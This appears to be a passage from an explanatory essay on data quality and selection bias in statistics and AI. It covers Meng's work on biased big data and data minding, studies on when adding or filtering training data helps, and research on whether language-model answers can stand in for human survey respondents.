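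Their main experiment used intensive care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained models to predict which patients would die, using 1,500 patients from each hospital for training and 400 for testing. They compared logistic regression, a method based on decision trees and a neural network. Their main measure was the AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

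Adding a second hospital's data had mixed results. With logistic regression, adding data from hospital 443 raised the AUC at one hospital by 0.08 but lowered it at another by 0.01. Replacing a hospital's own training data with another hospital's could even improve the model. At hospital 73, switching to data from hospital 199 raised the AUC by 0.06. A likely reason is that only 1.9% of hospital 73's patients died, or about 28 in 1,500 records, compared with 5% to 10% at the other hospitals. A model can learn little from so few deaths.

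Shen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart, and treated the hospitals as distant if the classifier could do this easily. They used this distance to predict which additions would help, then added records from three hospitals at a time to those of hospital 199.

| Training data for hospital 199 | AUC |
|---|---|
| Its own patients only | 0.842 |
| With the three closest hospitals | 0.855 |
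| With the three most distant hospitals | 0.826 |
| With a mixture of all the hospitals | 0.842 |

The order is as expected, but the differences are small for a test set that probably contains 20 to 40 deaths. Distance is also a weak predictor of the change in AUC. Their correlation across all pairs of hospitals was −0.30, so distance accounts for about 9% of the variation. For the neural network, data from even the three most distant hospitals slightly improved predictions at hospital 443.

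A second experiment, on census data, separates size from composition more clearly. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a person's income was high or low, then tested them on South Dakotans who weren't in the training data. When they added 12,000 Californians to a training set of 4,000 South Dakotans, accuracy fell by 2.5 to 3.5 points for four of the five types of model. When they instead kept the mixture at one-quarter South Dakotan throughout, accuracy rose as the dataset grew from 4,000 to 16,000 people. So the drop came from the change in composition, not the increase in size.

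The same Californian records were useful on a test set drawn from both states, where the larger dataset raised accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.6 points. This fits Meng's view that data quality depends on the particular study.

Shen and colleagues also built a toy example in which extra data does harm. One source follows a sine curve, and the other follows the same curve upside down. The setup is like the two-group example, except that the points aren't labeled by source. The model gets 10 points from the first source and 90 from the second. As points from the second source are added, the model's predictions move toward the upside-down curve, and its error on the first source grows.

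Later work has found the same dependence on the target. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness* (2026), researchers combined 1,000 intensive care patients from one hospital with 1,000 from another source. For nearly all combinations of hospital and patient subgroup, adding more samples did not reliably increase the gains, but some hospitals benefited from almost any addition.

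The losses were much larger in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI* (2026). A model trained only on mammograms from the target screening programme had an AUC of 0.737. When the researchers added abnormal mammograms, but no normal ones, from two outside collections, the AUC fell to 0.644 with one collection, 0.640 with the other and 0.620 with both. Adding only abnormal images is an extreme version of recording sick people more often than healthy ones. Because every outside image was abnormal, a model can learn to recognise where an image came from instead of what disease looks like.

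### What broad data offer and what filtering costs

The best argument for larger training sets is that a trained model needs enough examples of each kind of case, so more records of the same kind can improve it even though they do not reduce the bias of an average.

Suppose one web document in a million concerns a certain rare disease. A crawl of a billion documents contains 1,000 of them. A developer then filters the crawl and keeps the 10% that looks best written. If the filter treats the disease documents like any others, 100 remain. If most of the 1,000 are patients' forum posts, which the filter rates poorly, perhaps only 10 remain. The average document is now better, but the model has almost nothing to learn about the disease from. Comparisons of filtered and unfiltered data therefore depend heavily on the test. On a benchmark of exam questions, a filter that keeps textbook-like prose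 would raise the model's score, and losing the forum posts would hardly affect it.

Developers commonly use huge, diverse datasets for pretraining, the first stage of training, and small, carefully chosen ones for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good answers. *Theoretical Perspectives on Data Quality and Synergistic Effects* (Javanmard, Mirzasoleiman and Mirrokni, 2026) analyses this practice using a simplified language model that has to work out a linear rule from examples. In this analysis, pretraining works best with a balanced mixture of all categories. Fine-tuning works best with a small set of examples that are hard for the pretrained model, and too many examples can weaken what it learned earlier. Experiments that included a larger network, GPT-2, confirmed the results, but only on the same artificial task. The work therefore helps explain the practice but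 is weaker evidence that it is right for commercial models.

If a balanced mixture gives ten categories equal shares, a category that makes up 1% of the population is overrepresented tenfold. That would be a defect in a survey, but it may help a model. *Towards a statistical theory of data selection under weak supervision* (2023) goes further and concludes that insisting on unbiased selection of training examples is "unnecessary and sometimes harmful". It finds that a model trained on a well-chosen subset can beat one trained on the full sample. One effective method selects examples by how uncertain a rough preliminary model is about their labels. This selection depends on the inputs and not directly on the true labels, and selection of that kind does no harm in the two-group example.

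### Meng's representative subsets

In *Building Representative Miniatures out of Non-representative Big Data*, Meng (2022) proposes a way to turn a large biased dataset into a small representative one. The simplest version keeps each record with a probability inversely proportional to its chance of having entered the dataset, so that everyone in the population has the same chance of ending up in the subset.

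Suppose a million records from the first version of the two-group example include 900,000 from A and 100,000 from B. Keeping one in nine of the A records and all of the B records leaves 200,000, half from each group. Their average is 40%, the true rate, so discarding 80% of the data removes a 16-point error. But the subset doesn't help a model that uses the group as an input, because the full data already gave it the right rate for each group and the subset only leaves it fewer examples of A. In the second version, where sick members of B are overrepresented, the subset would help the model too, but only if the analyst also knew to drop half of the sick members of B.

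Survey weights require the same inclusion probabilities, so analysts who have them could weight the records instead of taking a subset. Meng still sees a use for subsets because many people who work with data don't know how to handle weights properly.

He also considers a harder case, in which the analyst knows the direction of the bias but only roughly how large it is. Suppose 60% of respondents answer yes to a question. In an earlier, similar survey, people who would say yes were 1.5 times as likely to respond as people who would say no. The analyst thinks the ratio this time is between 1.2 and 1.8. Meng shows that if the analyst keeps yes answers at a rate that is at least 70% but less than 100% of the rate for no answers, the bias will shrink for any ratio in that range. The table shows the result at 70%.

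| True response ratio | True share of yes | Error in the full sample | Error in the subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 55.6% | +4.4 points | −4.3 points |
| 1.5 | 50.0% | +10.0 points | +1.2 points |
| 1.8 | 45.5% | +14.5 points | +5.8 points |

At the low end of the range, the correction overshoots and gains almost nothing. If the true ratio were 1.1, it would make matters worse. Meng offers the example "purely for brainstorming purposes" and says the method needs careful study before general use, especially for questions with more than two possible answers.

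A developer who filters web text has no record of how much more likely one kind of document was to be written, posted and crawled than another, whereas the analyst in Meng's example knows the response ratio from an earlier survey. The analyst also has only one question, while people ask language models about nearly everything, and a subset that is representative for one question may be skewed for another.

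## Meng on generative AI, and when a model's answers count as evidence

An analyst can correct for selection only with some record of how people or documents entered a dataset, and most datasets lack one. In his commentary *Enhancing (publications on) data quality*, written before ChatGPT existed, Meng (2021) asked researchers to keep and publish such records.

### Data minding and data confession

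Meng uses "data minding" to mean strictly inspecting data before anyone analyses them. The inspector asks how researchers defined what they were measuring, how they collected and cleaned the data, and who has handled the data since. He uses "data confession" to mean that authors disclose anything that may have damaged their data.

He tried the inspection on eight articles in the same journal issue. One looked for changes over time in a database of terrorist events dating back to 1970. It found very few, and one of them coincided with January 1998, when the compilers began to accept only events that met at least five of six criteria. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a change in record-keeping for a change in terrorism. Another article studied heat waves and daily deaths around Montreal without saying whether each death was counted on the day it happened or the day it was reported.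 Heat waves usually last less than a week, so a reporting delay of a few days could hide much of their effect.

A third article used Twitter posts to study how public worries affect financial markets. Meng asks how Twitter users differ from the general public and, more usefully, whether they might resemble investors more closely than the general public does, since investors move markets. If so, Twitter posts could suit this study well even though their writers don't represent the general public.

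Authors have little reason to admit weaknesses in their work, because reviewers respond with criticism and requests for more. Meng points to medicine, where disclosing side effects is normal and nobody takes it as proof that a drug is useless. He worries about "garbage in, package out", in which an impressive analysis makes bad data hard to recognise.

The commentary mentions the data defect index once, to support the point that data quality depends on the purpose and the method. It doesn't discuss language models, but its questions are easy to apply to training data. A developer who can't calculate ρ for a web crawl can still record which sites the crawl reached and what each filter removed.

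### What Meng has written about language models

Meng wrote two columns about ChatGPT in 2023 for the Institute of Mathematical Statistics. In the first, he asked it for a plan to raise money for his journal and got eight sensible steps, none of them new to him. He was more impressed when it appreciated one of his puns without being asked. But he also wrote that almost everyone was "in the deep dark when it comes to the science behind ChatGPT". Without that information, he argued, nobody could rule out serious harm to society, though he thought it unlikely. His complaint is about secrecy and ignorance in general and does not single out the training data.

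The second column is more closely related to data quality. In August 2023 Meng asked two models to list representative articles he had written. GPT-3.5 listed five, one of which didn't exist. The newer GPT-4 listed six and gave the wrong authors for four. He warned that unchecked inventions like these could end up in the training data of later models, which would then repeat them until they looked true. He also noticed that GPT-4 had credited him with a comparison of software packages, a subject he has never published on. He suggested that to avoid that mistake, a model would have to learn from what is absent as well as what is present.

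Meng expects models to beat many people at judging whether a news headline is positive or negative, partly because they train on more data than any group of humans could handle. This argument from quantity is in tension with his 2018 paper, although he does call the knowledge in the models "incomplete or biased". His claim is easier to defend because he is comparing the model with one person's judgement, not with a random sample of opinion. It also helps that the study he had in mind used the headlines to predict the next day's stock market, so the usefulness of the labels could soon be checked against prices.

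Meng also dealt with AI as an editor. His editorials for *Harvard Data Science Review* included *Data Science and Engineering With Human in the Loop* (2023) and *AI (Agnostic and Independent) Data Science* (2023), whose full title includes the question of whether such a thing is possible. He and David Leslie of Queen Mary University of London also published *Future Shock* (2024), the editorial for the journal's special issue on generative AI. The title comes from a 1970 book by Alvin Toffler, and the university explains it as society's struggle to adapt to very fast change. Meng and Berman (2024) had announced the issue's questions for a panel discussion. The questions concern the strain on research and publishing, the effects on institutions and the options for regulators, and none is about whether a sample represents a population.

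Meng also co-wrote *Statistics and AI* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2025) with 19 others. The paper grew out of a three-hour webinar in March 2024. According to its abstract, the panel on publishing stressed data quality, but the abstract does not attribute the point to any one speaker.

Meng's most recent remarks are in an interview by Chen (2026), in *Statistician 2.0*, which first appeared in a newsletter in summer 2025. He describes language models as largely the product of "brute force", meaning huge datasets, huge numbers of parameters and a lot of computing power. He wasn't surprised that the Chinese company DeepSeek did so well with apparently far less, which he credits to better thinking. He also admits that statisticians would probably never have come up with language models.

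Meng worries about the scale and speed of generative AI, because a powerful system can make an irreversible mistake everywhere at once. He does not object to black boxes as such, since most people drive cars without understanding the engine. But he wants developers to build tools for auditing and interpreting AI systems while they build the systems, with statisticians as quality controllers from the start.

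Meng discusses generative AI in terms of his broader concern with where data come from and who checks them. He never applies the data defect index to a language model in the commentary, the two columns or the interview.

### Why a million generated answers can be worth a hundred people

The 2018 argument applies most directly to generative AI when researchers use a model in place of a survey. They describe a person to the model, such as a 45-year-old teacher from Ohio, and ask it to answer as that person would. These synthetic respondents are cheap, so a researcher can generate a million answers.

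Suppose k generated answers are independent. The mean squared error of their average is then

(μ_syn − μ)² + σ_syn² / k

where μ is the true population average, μ_syn is the average the model would settle on after endless runs, and σ_syn is the standard deviation of its answers. Generating more answers shrinks the second term. It does nothing to the first, which is the model's squared bias.

For example, suppose half of a population supports a policy but the model answers yes 55% of the time.

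| Generated answers | Standard error | Typical total error | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 points | 7.1 points | 50 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 5.2 points | 91 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | 5.0 points | 99 |
| 1 million | 0.05 points | 5.0 points | 100 |

With a million answers, the estimate is about 100 standard errors from the true value. This is the Big Data Paradox again, but Meng's identity doesn't apply, because it describes which real people a dataset records, and these answers come from a model, not from people in the population.

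A self-selected survey loses its selection error once it covers everyone, but generated answers never cover the population, so generating more of them won't get this researcher within 5 points of the true value.

The model can still be wrong about what each described person would say, even if a researcher matches those people to the census on age, sex and education, much as a pollster weights a sample. Matching corrects only the mix of people the model is asked to imitate.

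### Working out how many answers to use

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, use questions that real people have already answered to find the point at which a researcher should stop collecting a model's answers because more would only add false confidence.

1. They collect a set of earlier questions similar to the new one, with human answers to each, and have the model answer them too.
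2. For each question they build a confidence interval from the first k generated answers, somewhat wider than the textbook one.
3. They count how often the human average falls outside the interval. With few answers the intervals are wide and rarely miss. As k grows they close in on the model's own average and start to miss.
4. They choose the largest k up to which the share of misses never exceeds half the target error rate, so 2.5% for a 95% interval.

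The rate is halved because the human average is only an estimate. When an interval misses the true value, the human average falls on the far side of that value, and so also outside the interval, only about half the time.

The chosen k can also be used to grade the model. Huang and colleagues imagine the model as a call centre staffed by a hidden group of real people, picked at random from the population, with each query reaching one of them. Dividing k by the factor that widened the intervals gives an estimate of the size of this group.

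Their work parallels Meng's very closely but does not extend it, since they do not use the data defect correlation or mention him in their discussion of related work. For yes-or-no questions, they measure a model's error as the squared gap between the true and generated averages, divided by the variance of the generated answers. In the example above, that is 0.05² / (0.55 × 0.45), or about 0.0101. Its reciprocal is 99, almost the same as the effective sample size of 100. Their grade is stricter than this suggests in one respect, because it depends on the questions where the model does worst rather than on a typical question.

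They tested eight models on 385 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center and 412 school mathematics questions. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, all since overtaken by newer models. The intervals missed about as often as intended or less, while the grades varied a lot between models and between the two subjects.

The mathematical guarantee is weaker than the test results. With the 231 opinion questions used for calibration in each test, an interval that aims for 95% coverage is guaranteed only about 86%. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, and it assumes that the new question comes from the same pool as the old ones, which a pollster asking about yesterday's event doesn't have.

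### Two people against six models

Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo (2025), in *Synthetic social data*, compared synthetic respondents with very small groups of real ones. They took 15 questions about money, wellbeing and the role of government from the World Values Survey, a large international study, and treated its results for Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States as the truth. Six models answered the same questions in the role of people of various ages, classes and education levels. The researchers then drew random groups of real respondents and checked whether the groups' average or the models' average came closer to the survey results.

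| Real respondents | How often they beat the models |
|---|---|
| 1 | 47.5% |
| 2 | 60.8% |
| 16 | over 86% |
| 128 | 97.6% |

One person picked at random did almost as well as the models, even though a single answer is a very poor estimate of a national average. The models did better on some questions than on others. If their error had been the same size on every question, relative to how much people's answers differ, a rough calculation suggests that 16 people would have beaten the models about 98% of the time. The actual figure was lower because the models came fairly close on some questions, but a researcher without human answers would not know which ones.

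Ivetta and colleagues also report that 94% of the models' averages differed significantly from the human ones. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with enough generated answers even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant.

The comparison also favored the humans because the small groups came from the same survey that supplied the correct answers, so they shared its question wording and any recruitment bias. A real poll of 16 people would have its own refusals and misunderstandings. The researchers did test unrepresentative groups, such as upper-class people with only primary education, some with as few as three members. Most of these groups beat the models more often than not, but their members had also agreed to take part in a carefully run survey.

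### Beyond the average

Besides averages, many researchers want to learn from a survey which answers go together and whether one thing seems to lead to another. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, examined this with 37 models and a survey in which 263 Lithuanian employees answered 68 questions about change at work, engagement and performance. The models received real employees' profiles and filled in the same questionnaire.

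The models got the direction of most relationships right. When the researchers changed a profile from an ordinary employee to a manager, the answers moved by 0.49 standard deviations, compared with a real difference of 0.46. For education, the answers moved by 0.33, compared with a real difference of 0.44. The models had rarely memorised the questions, and those that had did no better. In earlier work that Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė describe, GPT-3 also reproduced the direction of several political differences between groups of Americans.

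The models did less well on the overall score, which combines six aspects of similarity to the human data. The best model scored 0.81. A standard statistical method without a language model, fitted to the answers of other employees, scored 0.82, and the real answers of the people being imitated scored 0.89. The comparison is slightly unfair to the models, because the statistical method needs human answers to the same questionnaire and a model can work without them. But a researcher who has no human answers also can't check how similar the model's answers are to real ones.

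The models' answers were also too uniform. Within one questionnaire, a real person's answers had a standard deviation of 1.19 points on average, compared with 0.79 for a synthetic respondent. A simple classifier could tell the two apart almost perfectly. Of seven indirect effects that were absent from the human data, such as one attitude influencing performance by way of another, four were significant in the synthetic data. When the researchers trained a prediction model on synthetic answers and tested it on real people, it did worse than guessing the average every time. The same kind of model trained on human answers explained 28% of the variation.

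Synthetic data might therefore help a scientist decide which hypothesis to test first, since the direction of an effect is often enough for that. But publishing the synthetic result as a finding risks reporting an effect that doesn't exist.

Data minding applies to the benchmark too. The employees volunteered for an anonymous online questionnaire, 76% of them were women, and they answered in March and April 2020, as Lithuania entered its first COVID-19 lockdown. The study measures how well models imitate these 263 people, which may differ from how well they imitate Lithuanian workers in general.

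### Claims that need a sample and claims that don't

All three studies could measure the models' errors only because real people had answered the same questions. A claim about a population needs either representative data or an outside benchmark to test the estimate against, and generated answers provide neither. Human answers may also become less reliable as benchmarks. Ivetta and colleagues cite research in which about a third of survey participants used AI tools to help answer.

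Other claims can be checked one at a time, whatever data produced them. Meng's request for "representative articles" involves both kinds of claim. Anyone can look up whether an article exists and who wrote it, so a model's invented reference does little harm to a reader who checks. But checking five real articles can't show whether they represent his work, because that depends on how they compare with the more than 150 publications they came from.

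Mathematics is the clearest case, because a proof-checking program can check each step of a proof, whoever or whatever wrote it. If an AI system wrote the proof, its training data have no bearing on whether each step follows from the ones before it, however skewed those data were.
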